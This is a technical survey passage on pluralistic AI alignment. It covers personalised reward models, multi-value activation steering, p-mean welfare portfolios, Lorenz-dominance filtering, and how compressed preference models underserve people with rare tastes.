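A written description can replace a person's basis weights, the numbers that represent their tastes, but not the stakeholder weights. Someone could tell an assistant "I like short, blunt answers" instead of having a model infer those basis weights from their choices. But the assistant can't learn from that sentence how much this person should count when others disagree. Activation steering, which adds vectors to a model's internal state while it writes, still needs a weight vector as input.

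### Descriptions and past choices in the prompt

In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1.3 million examples covering 90 kinds of preference, such as communication style. For each one, a person can want more, want less, or not care. About 93% of the examples come from Reddit.

Because the Reddit posts are anonymous, each "user" in Li and colleagues' data is a composite, not one of a million real people as the title suggests. A language model rated how strongly each reply showed each quality. Li and colleagues then took two contrasting replies to the same post and labelled one as preferred. To create a matching user, they collected other replies and comparisons with a similar profile, and had a language model write a description. These composites are probably more consistent than real people.

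Two methods train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to favour the preferred reply. In-context alignment puts the description and past choices directly into the prompt. Preference-bridged alignment first converts them into a list of 90 entries, each positive, negative or neutral, and then puts the non-neutral ones into the prompt as short phrases.

Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% across four benchmarks. A model is correct on a test pair if it favours the preferred response by a wider margin than a reference model does. The table shows the accuracy of the versions trained on all the data.

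| Benchmark | Best off-the-shelf model | In-context | Preference-bridged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General values, such as honesty | 59.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| PRISM | 66.9% | 68.2% | 55.9% |
| Opposing styles from Personalized Soups | 49.4% | 63.3% | 81.7% |
| Their own test set, all inputs | 51.0% | 75.2% | 71.1% |

The gains are large where preferences were designed to conflict and small on PRISM, the only one of the four built from real people's choices in conversations with models. In-context alignment scored higher on PRISM (76.7%) when trained on only 7% of the data, so training on the full dataset seems to have made it worse at unfamiliar preferences. Li and colleagues manually inspected PRISM and found that most pairs reflect widely shared values such as friendliness. This fits the finding that one common reward predicts PRISM choices about as well as personal rewards do.

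On its own test set, in-context alignment scored 91.4% when given only a description of the user, and about 59% when given only the user's past posts or past choices. But a language model wrote each description by comparing the two responses in that same test pair, knowing which one was preferred, so the description reveals much of the answer. Real users would write their descriptions before seeing either response, so the 91.4% doesn't show that self-descriptions would work as well.

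Reversing a user's preferences is a better test of whether the models use information about that user. When Li and colleagues reversed both the past choices and the correct answers on the Personalized Soups benchmark, their two models changed their choice about 60% of the time, compared with 5% to 15% for off-the-shelf models. So the personal information affects the output, but often not enough to change which response the model chooses.

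### Letting people correct the summary

A description can also be the output of a preference model. The method in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) shows people what it has inferred about them and lets them correct it.

A language model lists reasons someone might choose each option in a domain and condenses them into ten named qualities, such as "emotional depth" for films. The method then finds a direction in embedding space for each quality and fits a person's ten weights to their choices. Naming the qualities from the start avoids the problem of learned basis rewards with no fixed meaning.

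Suppose someone picks a funny film over an action film. The method might infer that they like humour and aren't into action. If they remove the second statement, it counts as a zero for action. The fitting step then balances the recorded choices against the corrected statements:

(loss on choices) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ is the list of ten weights, θ̄ is the list implied by the person's corrections, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The words are an interface to the weight vector, which still produces the predictions.

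Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices, a second could also confirm or remove the inferences, and a third could also move each inference along a five-level scale.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named qualities against ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
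| Adding confirm-or-remove corrections | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding five-level corrections | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The first row uses a weak baseline. Ten directions from principal component analysis, which needs no language model, predicted film choices about as well as the named qualities, although the named qualities did better on dilemmas. The corrections helped most for people who had made few choices.

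In all four tests, people preferred the summary that used their corrections, including in the film test, where confirming and removing inferences didn't improve accuracy. (The accuracy figures use settings tuned afterwards, while the summaries used the live settings, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable.) So an operator who shows people their profiles shouldn't treat approval as proof that the profiles are right.

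The method also looks less promising for chatbot responses than for films. Its 15 named qualities for responses, such as conciseness, captured only 6% of the variation between responses, and Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test them with people.

### Why steering one value moves another

A language model represents each token internally as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a direction d to this list, multiplied by a strength α. For several values at once, the new activations are

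h + α₁d₁ + … + α_K·d_K

where h is the original list. Changing the strengths requires no training.

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found activation directions for four values relevant to climate change discussions: accuracy, economics and technology, social justice, and duties to future generations. They ran a model on 1,255 questions with a neutral prompt and again with a persona that stressed one value, such as an environmental justice advocate. The direction for each value is the average difference in activations between the two runs, scaled to length 1.

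These directions are far from perpendicular, partly because they all contain a general shift towards opinionated writing. The cosine similarity between the directions for social justice and future generations was 0.87, where 0 would mean perpendicular. Adding 1 unit of the social justice direction therefore also moves the activations 0.87 units along the future generations direction, and increasing the strength scales both movements by the same factor.

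The correction subtracts some of the second direction. If there were only these two values, adding 4.11 units of social justice and subtracting 3.58 units of future generations would give

- a push along social justice of 4.11 − 0.87 × 3.58 ≈ 1
- a push along future generations of 0.87 × 4.11 − 3.58 ≈ 0

For K values, let G be the K-by-K table of overlaps and w the requested weights. The strengths α produce pushes of G·α, so the correction sets

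α = G⁻¹·w

and the pushes then equal w exactly. This guarantee only covers the activations at the layer where the model adds the vectors. Later layers can still mix the values.

To measure the effect on text, Pan and colleagues had a language model compare steered and unsteered responses. The net steering effect is the steered response's win rate on the requested value minus its average win rate on the others. On Llama-3.2-3B, the correction raised the net effect from 5.9% to 14.0%. Most of the gain came from reducing emphasis on the other values, since the win rate on the requested value rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%.

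The effect was smaller on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where the same type of direction went from 1.0% to 3.4%. The correction still worked with more values. It raised the net effect from −3.5% to 9.0% with eight values and from 6.0% to 17.8% with twelve.

### Requests for several values at once

All those results are for requests that put full weight on one value. A shared decision usually gives some weight to several values, and the evidence for the correction is much weaker for such mixed requests. The table shows net steering effects for five of them, with equal weights on the values named. The last column shows the effects of a plain instruction to emphasise those values.

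| Requested values | No correction | Correction | Instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, social justice | −5.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy, future generations | 0.0% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Economics, future generations | 0.5% | −1.3% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy, economics, social justice | −6.0% | −3.7% | 4.3% |
| Accuracy, social justice, future generations | −2.5% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| **Average** | **−2.6%** | **1.9%** | **6.2%** |

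The average gain of about 4.5 points from the correction is not statistically significant, and the instruction did at least as well on every request. The experiment also doesn't test steering's supposed main advantage, because every mixed request used equal weights. That advantage is that steering accepts exact weights such as 0.7 and 0.3, which a plain instruction leaves out.

The correction made things worse for the pair economics and future generations, whose directions overlap by 0.76. The failure was clearer in a follow-up with social justice and future generations, where the correction reduced the net effect from 15.5% to 3.5%. Pan and colleagues argue that separating such similar directions requires large opposing strengths.

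I'm not convinced the strengths are the reason.

 

Based on the published overlaps, the strengths for this pair should be about the same overall size as those for accuracy with economics, where the correction helped (5.5% against −0.5%). A simpler explanation is that adding two similar directions already steers the model strongly along both, so there is less to correct.

Instructions are sensitive to wording. For single values, three phrasings of the same request gave net effects of 12.6%, 21.5% and 29.2%. Instructions and steering work well together. On 100 questions, an instruction alone reached 17.1% and corrected steering alone reached 12.9%, while the instruction with half-strength steering reached 27.7%, with about the same fluency as steering alone.

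*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested a wider range of preferences, using 36 vectors for writing traits on two models. Traits that affect a whole response, such as a formal tone or step-by-step structure, were among the easiest to steer. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the hardest. Many vectors became less effective when the task changed from answering short questions to writing summaries or emails.

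Combining two vectors reduced the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. One method, similar to but simpler than the correction by Pan and colleagues, removed the second vector's overlap with the first. The score still fell by 16 points on one model and 29 on the other, and the text was often incoherent. With four vectors, most methods produced text with little or no sign of the requested traits. The methods that kept the text coherent average the vectors at a fixed total strength, so each of four vectors gets only a quarter of it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the total strength as traits are added, which would require retuning it each time.

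### Can steering represent a group?

Giving every stakeholder their own direction can't work for a large population. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 directions can be independent. With 5,000 stakeholders, the table of overlaps between directions has no inverse, so the correction, which requires that inverse, is undefined.

Steering directions for a few shared values avoid this limit. The added vector is linear in w, so an operator can average everyone's requested weights, as with basis weights, and steer once with the result. But averaging many people's requests produces the kind of mixed request on which steering has performed worst.

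*Personalize Your LLM* (2025) reports a rare test of steering for a group. The method pools preference data generated from all the users' histories and finds one shared set of directions. The shared directions outperformed those fitted to single users, perhaps because pooling provides more data. But as with pooled comparisons, users who contribute more examples have more influence on the result.

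### What happens when a prompt describes a group?

A description of one person fits easily into a prompt, but descriptions of thousands of people have to be summarised first. Summarising them combines these people's preferences without making explicit how much weight each person gets.

Suppose 700 people want short answers and 300 want detailed ones, and the assistant's prompt summarizes this as "most people prefer short answers". If an operator doubles the weight of the 300, their share of the total weight rises from 30% to 46%. The summary is still true, so it stays the same, and so do the assistant's answers. Adding the percentages would fix this, but then the prompt would contain numeric weights again.

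Summaries by language models can also distort the balance of opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions, and compared summaries by 18 models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds, citing the same research, that the order of the opinions affects the summary, which would mean that a person's influence depends partly on where their opinion appears.

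A prompt could instead list everyone's ratings and state the rule for combining them. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) tested this with four small models and 1,000 invented groups of two, four or eight people. Accuracy began to fall beyond about 100 ratings, roughly the number produced by just six people rating 16 drafts. Worked examples in the prompt helped, and accuracy also depended on whether the ratings were grouped by person or by item. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but ordinary code can add up a million ratings without error.

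If the prompt doesn't state a rule for combining people's preferences, the model usually picks an outcome anyway. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one best for the less satisfied person. Without a rule, the models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time, but they differed in how often they favoured each outcome. Switching models could therefore change the balance between total satisfaction and protection of the worst-off without anyone deciding to change it.

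All three models were able to follow either rule, and they applied both perfectly when Du told them which to use. When the users said the model shouldn't decide how to trade off their preferences, it almost always explained the alternatives and asked them to choose.

A safer design keeps the descriptions separate, much as DeepMind's system for finding agreement did with people's opinions. A model predicts each person's reaction to each draft, and ordinary code combines the predictions. With 16 drafts and a panel of 174 people, this takes 2,784 predictions per question, which is practical for a public consultation but probably too slow and expensive for every message in a chat.

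## Can one setting for inequality aversion replace a weight for each stakeholder?

The parameter p can replace stakeholder weights only if an operator wants to treat everyone alike and can put their rewards on a comparable scale. The operator then sets one number, whether the model serves three people or a million, and doesn't have to decide who deserves extra weight. For each p, the best policy is also the best one for some set of stakeholder weights, with more weight on whoever is worse off.

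However, the same p gives an individual less protection in a larger group. Suppose response A is worth 0.1 to one person and 1 to everyone else, while response B is worth 0.9 to everyone. With ten people, B wins once p falls below about 0.85. With 1,000 people, p has to fall below about −2.5, and with a million, below about −5.9. The threshold drops because the p-mean depends on the share of people who are badly off, and one person is a smaller share of a larger group. An operator who tunes p on a small panel and then uses it for a whole country will protect each person much less than the panel tests suggest.

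### A few policies can cover every p

Operators may not know which p they want until they see what each setting does. Kim and colleagues therefore compute a small set of policies, called a portfolio. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every p from minus infinity to 1, it contains a policy whose p-mean is at least α times the highest that any policy can reach. With α = 0.9, an operator can pick any p and find a policy in the portfolio that achieves at least 90% of the highest possible p-mean.

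A small set of policies is enough because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. Suppose the best policy at p = −1 has a p-mean of 50, and the best achievable value at p = 0 is 55. That policy scores at least 50 at p = 0, which is 91% of 55, so it covers every p from −1 to 0. The portfolio needs another policy only once the best achievable value has risen by more than about 11%.

The algorithm works upwards from a low value of p:

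1. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of stakeholders, and find the best policy there.
2. Search for a higher p up to which this policy is still α-approximate. The search keeps a lower and an upper bound, tests the midpoint, and moves one of the bounds there.
3. Find the best policy for the new p, and repeat until p reaches 1.

The starting value p₀ is low enough that the p-mean there is at most 1/α times the minimum, so the first policy also covers every lower value of p. With α = 0.9, p₀ is about −65.6 for 1,000 people and −131 for a million.

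Let κ be the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The best achievable p-mean always lies between the two, so it can rise by a factor of at most κ over the whole range of p. This limits the size of the portfolio to the order of

ln κ / ln(1/α)

For κ = 100 and α = 0.9, this is about 44. The search uses a stricter test at the midpoints to finish sooner. That test guarantees a rise of only about 5% per policy, so the proven maximum is 88 policies.

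N doesn't appear in this bound. It affects only how many times the algorithm has to find a best policy, and the effect is small. For the same κ and α, going from 1,000 people to a million raises the limit on each search from 21 halvings to 22.

But κ may grow with the population, since a million people are more likely than ten to include someone who gets almost nothing. If the smallest possible reward falls from 1 to 0.01 while the largest stays at 100, the figure of 44 rises to 87.

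Covering every set of weights is much harder than covering every p. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, build portfolios of language models for all weight vectors over d rewards, and prove a size limit of

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/a))^(d−1)

Here μ controls the relative error, which is at most 2μ, and a controls an additional absolute error. With μ = 0.05 and a = 0.01, the limit is about 1,100 policies for two rewards, 920,000 for three and 5 × 10^25 for ten. In practice the algorithm trains far fewer, because it skips weightings that its existing policies already cover. But the limit still grows exponentially with the number of rewards, while the limit for p doesn't grow with the number of people.

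### How small were the portfolios in practice?

Kim and colleagues tested their method on three decision problems, none of which involved a language model. In the first, a simulated taxi divides its time between four routes. In the second, an agency distributes aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The third uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages about maternal and child health. Health workers can also phone a limited number of people each week, and a policy decides whom to call.

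The table gives each portfolio's result at its worst value of p, as a share of the best p-mean available. For comparison, it shows the average result of portfolios built from the same number of random values of p.

| Problem | Policies | Portfolio | Random values of p | Searches for a best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 99.8% | 88.8% | 43 |
| Health calls | 3 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 15 |
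| Health calls | 7 | 100% | 95.3% | 69 |
| Taxi | 3 | 97% | 65% | 44 |
| Taxi | 10 | 99% | 65% | 144 |

These portfolios are much smaller than the theoretical upper limit. A version of the algorithm that uses less computation searches only once per policy, at the midpoint of the interval that its existing policies seem to cover worst. It reached 92.1% with four policies for disaster aid and 92% with three for the taxi.

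The searches were unusually easy in two of the problems because the algorithm picked from ready-made policies, 200 for health calls and 10,000 for disaster aid. With a language model, each search could require a training run, unless the developer already has a conditioned policy. Training can also miss the best policy, which probably explains why a taxi portfolio of eight policies reached only 87%, less than the portfolio of three.

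In the health example, Kim and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of calls for 2,100 people and counted how often each person listened to the messages for more than 30 seconds. One portfolio, built with α = 0.6, contained three policies that benefited different age and education groups. Staff could compare these three policies and choose one without having to understand what p means.

Yet a single policy achieved 92.4% of the best p-mean at every p in this problem. The choice between policies can therefore matter a lot to particular groups even if it hardly affects the p-mean. For three people, outcomes of (1, 4, 4) and (4, 1, 4) have the same p-mean at every p, so a portfolio never needs both. An operator who cares which person gets 1 has to look at each person's outcome, because changing p can't separate the two.

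### Does the welfare function change what a language model writes?

The inequality-aversion setting made little difference in the early language-model test by Bakker and colleagues, which chose among 16 drafts by predicted welfare. The project involved 3,211 people in 746 small groups.

Choosing among drafts did help. On questions that divided a group, the version that maximised average agreement produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for a version that showed drafts without selecting among them.

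A further experiment compared the average, the geometric mean and the minimum as selection rules. If the inequality-aversion setting had worked as intended, statements chosen for the least satisfied person should have had the highest minimum agreement. Only one of the nine comparisons had a confidence interval that excluded chance. In that one, statements chosen by the average had the higher minimum, but a single such result among nine could easily be luck.

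The way Bakker and colleagues trained their reward model may have contributed. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but the researchers converted each person's ratings into pairs and trained the model to predict which statement in a pair that person preferred. Such pairs don't fix the zero point of each person's predicted scores, so the model could rank the drafts correctly for every person and still be wrong about who agrees least. That could make every rule except the average select the wrong draft.

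Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the welfare function while the text is being written. They represent each person by a language model that reflects that person's opinion, and define the person's utility as the log-probability this model gives to a statement. They then search over possible continuations for the statement with the highest minimum utility. This improved the result for the worst-off person compared with several baselines, including the Habermas Machine, which revises complete statements in response to criticism and chooses between them by vote.

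A welfare function can have a measurable effect when it guides the writing itself. But language models did the scoring in this test, and the search was designed to raise a score very similar to the one they gave. Nobody asked people whether they agreed more with the resulting statements.

Blair and Larson also give a reason to prefer p = 0 when the system can randomise. In the earlier example, where two people want response A and a third wants B, the best mixture at p = 0 gives A two thirds of the time and B one third. No group could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it as its members like. The third person controls one third of the probability and already gets B one third of the time. Economists say such a mixture is in the core. Always choosing A isn't in the core, because the third person could do better by assigning their third to B.

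For this part of their work, Blair and Larson measure utility by probability instead of log-probability, because log-probabilities are never positive and the geometric mean needs utilities that aren't negative. The measure of a person's satisfaction therefore changes with the welfare function.

### Removing unequal outcomes with Lorenz dominance

A developer can also apply Lorenz dominance, a test economists use to compare income distributions, to remove needlessly unequal outcomes first and leave the final choice open. The test sorts each outcome's rewards from lowest to highest and takes running totals. For two people, rewards of (5, 3) give running totals of 3 and 8, and rewards of (8, 0) give 0 and 8. The first outcome dominates the second because its totals are at least as high in both places and higher in one.

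By a standard result, an outcome that Lorenz-dominates another has at least as high a p-mean for every p up to 1. If the order of two outcomes changes with p in that range, neither dominates the other. Statement A from the first section, worth (1, 4, 4), has running totals of 1, 5 and 9, and statement B, worth (2, 3, 3), has totals of 2, 5 and 8. Neither dominates, so the test eliminates neither.

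Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, add a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that makes the test less strict. Instead of the running totals alone, they compare

λ · (sorted rewards) + (1 − λ) · (running totals)

At λ = 0, this is the ordinary Lorenz test. At λ = 1, it removes an outcome only if another is better after both are sorted. For (6, 3) and (8, 0), the first entries are 3 and 0 whatever λ is, and the second entries are 9 − 3λ and 8. So (6, 3) removes (8, 0) only if λ is at most 1/3.

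They used this to plan a new transport line in Xi'an and in Amsterdam. They divided each city's areas into two to ten groups by house price, and rewarded the planner for the share of each group's travel demand that the line met. A neural network learned to build different lines for different target rewards. They kept the training examples closest to the outcomes that passed the Lorenz test, while an older method, Pareto Conditioned Networks, keeps those closest to the Pareto front.

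In Xi'an, the older method ended with fewer than ten policies when there were up to three groups, but more than 60 when there were ten. The basic Lorenz method always ended with fewer than ten. The older method generally scored well on hypervolume with few groups, but its score collapsed with more than seven, while the Lorenz method continued to work. At every group count, the Lorenz method also scored higher on total reward multiplied by a measure of equality. Raising λ gave a wider choice of lines but lowered this score.

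This suggests that a preference for equality can make training easier as well as shorten the list of results. But ten groups is still a small number, and the network needs a separate target for each as input. λ also acts during training, when the method decides which examples to keep, so it can't be adjusted at runtime as p can.

The Lorenz test can also keep very unequal outcomes if their total is high enough. For example, (3, 4) doesn't eliminate (8, 0), because its total is 7 rather than 8. Michailidis and colleagues tried to steer training away from such cases by measuring distance to a more balanced target. With many groups, one version of this target did well on a measure of average utility, but it kept almost as many policies as the older method.

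### Several policies for many people

Portfolios can also serve people directly, with different people using different policies. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Few for Many*, look for K solutions that together cover a much larger number of objectives. They count each objective only by the solution that serves it best. With equal weights, their method minimises

the largest, over all objectives, of (the smallest shortfall among the K solutions)

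where the shortfall is the distance from the objective's ideal value. Taking a maximum and a minimum makes this function hard to optimise with gradients, so they also developed a smooth approximation.

In one test, they generated 128 random cost functions and looked for a few solutions to cover them all. With five solutions, the highest remaining cost averaged 0.19 for the smooth version, 0.49 for the original, and 0.92 for a method that minimises the average cost. It averaged 3.56 for five solutions each optimised for all 128 objectives under random weights. With ten solutions, the smooth version reduced the highest cost to 0.08. They also ran tests with 1,024 objectives.

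This suits personalised outputs, such as Lin and colleagues' example of making a few versions of an advertisement for a large and varied audience. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) has a similar aim, but tries to serve users who have different preferences with a single model, by using more computation at runtime.

For a shared output, the same method can leave out the option a group needs. Suppose three responses are worth (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2.5, 2.5) to two people. If K = 2, the best set contains the first two responses, and each person gets 4 from their own favourite. But if both people have to use the same response, one of them gets 0, because the set leaves out the compromise. The portfolios of Kim and colleagues avoid this problem because every policy in them is meant to serve the whole population.

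### One dial treats everyone alike

The p-mean gives the same result if any two people swap utilities. This is appealing for a public assistant, because nobody can get extra influence through the inequality-aversion setting. The p-mean is a poor fit for a company that wants a project's manager to count for more than a visitor, or for a medical assistant that should give patients more say than insurers.

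An operator can add stakeholder weights s₁ to s_N to the formula:

(s₁·u₁^p + … + s_N·u_N^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. As p falls, the weights matter less, and in the limit the formula returns the minimum whatever the weights are, as long as none is zero. So doubling a group's weight has a large effect at some values of p and almost none at others. The argument for small portfolios still works for one fixed set of weights, but the portfolio's guarantee no longer holds if those weights change.

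### Whose scale counts?

Every use of p also assumes that a reward of 2 means the same thing for different people. Suppose response X is worth 6 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and response Y is worth 3 to each. The table shows what happens if we multiply Ben's rewards by 4.

| Rule | Original: X (6, 2), Y (3, 3) | Ben's rewards × 4: X (6, 8), Y (3, 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | X, by 4 to 3 | Y, by 7.5 to 7 |
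| Geometric mean | X, by 3.46 to 3 | X, by 6.93 to 6 |
| Minimum | Y, by 3 to 2 | X, by 6 to 3 |

Ben prefers Y in both columns. The larger scale changes the chosen response to Y under the average, but away from Y under the minimum because Ben no longer looks like the worse-off person.

We can't tell from Bradley–Terry data which column is right. The original gap of 1 between Ben's rewards means he picks Y over X 73% of the time, and a gap of 4 means 98%. We can tell these two rates apart in the data, but not whether Ben cares more or just answers more carefully. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a more extreme example. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and correct health information to dangerous advice. The choice rates are almost identical, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

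Asking for scores directly doesn't solve the problem. According to *PEBS* (2026), some annotators use only part of a 0–100 scale, some spread their scores widely, and some start from a higher baseline. A developer can estimate and correct for these habits, but the correction may also remove real differences in how strongly people feel.

The missing zero point is a separate problem. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that utilities from two domains aren't comparable if annotators never compare items across them. The same is true of two people, because nobody compares a response for themselves with a response for someone else. Which changes matter depends on the rule:

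| Rule | Add the same constant to everyone | Add a different constant to each person | Multiply each person's rewards by a different factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Same choice | Same choice | Choice can change |
| Geometric mean | Choice can change | Choice can change | Same choice |
| Minimum | Same choice | Choice can change | Choice can change |
| Other p below 1 | Choice can change | Choice can change | Choice can change |

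Even the size of a portfolio depends on the zero point. Suppose rewards run from 1 to 100, and a developer adds 900 to all of them. Rewards now run from 901 to 1,000, so every policy achieves at least 90% of the best p-mean at every p. Any single policy then counts as a complete portfolio for α = 0.9, although the policies have not changed. A guarantee of 90% therefore means little unless zero represents something clear, such as a response that is useless to the person.

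*Optimal Voting* (2026) instead needs only people's rankings. It treats utilities as random and picks the option with the highest expected p-mean given those rankings. The assumed distribution of utilities puts everyone on a common scale, so a different assumption could change the winner.

The geometric mean seems the most practical choice when people's scales are unreliable, because it only needs a zero point for each person. A developer could use the current assistant's answer as zero and measure how much each person gains from a new one. But the geometric mean requires everyone to gain, and in a large population almost any new answer will be worse for someone. Measuring each person's average gain over many questions would help.

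## Who is served worse when preferences are compressed and estimated?

People with rare tastes usually get the least accurate predictions, and a decent average accuracy can hide this. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on DSP, a dataset they adapted so that 15% of its simulated users had minority tastes. A single reward model shared by all users predicted 78.8% of the majority's choices but only 31.5% of the minority's. Its overall accuracy was still 71.7%.

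People who answer few questions also lose influence under some training methods. When an operator configures the model to protect the worst-off, random errors and exaggerated answers can determine who seems worst off.

### Rare tastes disappear first

Suppose 990 people differ only in how much detail they like, and ten differ only in how much they like religious language. The tastes are equally strong, and the two qualities are unrelated across responses. If the model has only one basis reward, detail is the best choice because it captures 99% of the variation in people's rewards. The model then predicts the ten people's choices no better than chance.

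A developer could easily miss this. If the model gets 90% of choices right for everyone whose taste it can represent, its overall accuracy is 89.6%, and adding a second basis reward would raise that only to 90%. Bose and colleagues choose the number of basis rewards by held-out accuracy, and a gain of 0.4 points can be too small to distinguish from noise.

Changing the stakeholder weights can't restore the lost preference. The ten people's fitted weights on detail are close to zero, so giving them half of the total weight only shrinks everyone else's combined reward for detail. The ranking of responses stays the same, but because the reward is smaller, the KL penalty keeps the policy a little closer to the reference model.

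More basis rewards would help, but each person would have to answer more questions, and ten people's comparisons would have to be enough to identify a direction in an embedding with thousands of dimensions. This is hard even in favourable conditions. When Eldagla and colleagues gave each simulated user a different taste, their method matched about half of the users to someone else's taste.

### Personalised models still favour common tastes

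Accuracy can fall below chance for a minority that wants the opposite of what the majority wants, as in DSP. Personalisation often doesn't fix this. The table shows accuracy on DSP and on PersonalLLM, where the minority is the 15% of simulated users whose preferences have the least support among the other users. GPO and P-RLHF are existing personalised methods.

| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
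| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common reward | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Further training on the minority only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Giving extra weight to the minority's comparisons helped both groups on PersonalLLM. On DSP, the minority gained 3 points over P-RLHF and the majority lost 2, which is a net loss because the majority is much larger.

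PAFO starts with one personalised model trained on everyone, then trains a separate specialist copy further on each minority group. For each comparison, a final model learns to reproduce the reward difference that the specialist for that user's group predicts. This helped the minority without making results worse for the majority, but it achieved only about a third of the gain from training on the minority alone. The developer also has to know everyone's group during training.

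Training a separate model for each person avoids the need for groups. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a minority user as someone whose choices match the majority vote less than half the time. For one of the eight simulated PersonalLLM users, the match rate was 33%. A reward model trained for that user alone preserved their preferences, but the shared personalised model with the best average accuracy preserved them only partly. However, separate models need a lot of data from each person, and training them reduced scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

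The evidence for such large gaps comes from simulated users. In the Reddit summary data, majority votes matched 81% to 87% of the choices of each of the five busiest raters, so none of them counts as a minority user. On PRISM, Zhang, Lin and colleagues sorted people into groups with between 18 and 930 comparisons each. P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.3% when every comparison counted equally and 65.2% when every group did, so it was about as accurate for small groups as for large ones. But the method formed these groups itself, and it could still be inaccurate for a person with unusual tastes in a group where its average accuracy is high.

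### Busy raters can count for more

Suppose Ana answers 200 questions and ten other people answer 20 each. Ana picks the more detailed response 90% of the time, and the others pick it 10% of the time. If a developer pools all the comparisons, the detailed response wins half the time because Ana's answers offset those of the other ten people. A common reward fitted to this data would score detailed and less detailed responses equally. If the developer instead gives each person equal total weight, the detailed response wins only 17% of the time.

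Reward Basis Decomposition pools everyone's comparisons, while LoRe averages each person's loss first. Pooling also affects the personal part of the reward. Eldagla and colleagues penalise everyone's deviation from the shared part equally, regardless of how many comparisons they provide, so relative to the data, the penalty is ten times as strong for someone with 20 comparisons as for someone with 200. This is a reasonable guard against noise, but it makes infrequent raters look more typical than they are.

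Averaging the loss within each person also has a drawback, because it can make the shared estimate noisier. Suppose 500 people give five comparisons each and another 500 give 200 each, for a total of 102,500. With equal weight per person, the people who gave five comparisons supply half of the weight, so the shared estimate is as noisy as one from about 9,800 equally weighted comparisons. Nobody seems to have measured which loss serves people better. LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition differ in too many other ways for their results to settle the question.

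Pooling can hide a strong minority preference even when everyone contributes the same number of comparisons. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B 55.3% of the time, and the other 10% choose A only 2% of the time. The pooled data show a tie. But on the Bradley–Terry scale, the first group prefers A by 0.21 and the second prefers B by 3.89, so B has the higher average reward by about 0.2. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in total welfare. Fitting each person's or group's reward before averaging avoids this problem, but requires enough comparisons from each.

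### Asking the right people

Developers often use a language model to guess people's choices and pay for real answers only where they can afford them. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, choose which answers to buy with the same kind of welfare function as the p-mean. Here a person's utility U is the accuracy of their training labels: 1 minus the average squared error of the guessed probabilities, with no error for real answers. The value of buying one answer is roughly

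(expected reduction in error) × (person's weight) × (U + 0.5)^(p−1)

At p = −5, an answer from someone with U = 0.7 is about 2.5 times as valuable as an equally informative one from someone with U = 0.9. The method always collects the most valuable answer next, then updates that person's U.

Again using simulated people, Ding and colleagues obtained 20% of the true answers, doubled the weight of a chosen group and set p to −5. Policies trained on the resulting labels closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average predictive accuracy between policies trained only on guesses and policies trained only on true answers.

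The method also has to estimate the errors before any answers are available, so it treats the average prediction of three other language models as the truth. Suppose all the models give a 90% chance that someone will pick A, but this person always picks B. The method's estimate of the squared error is 0.09, while the actual error is 0.81. It will therefore tend to overlook people whose answers every model gets wrong in the same way.

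### Max-min training needs data from the minority

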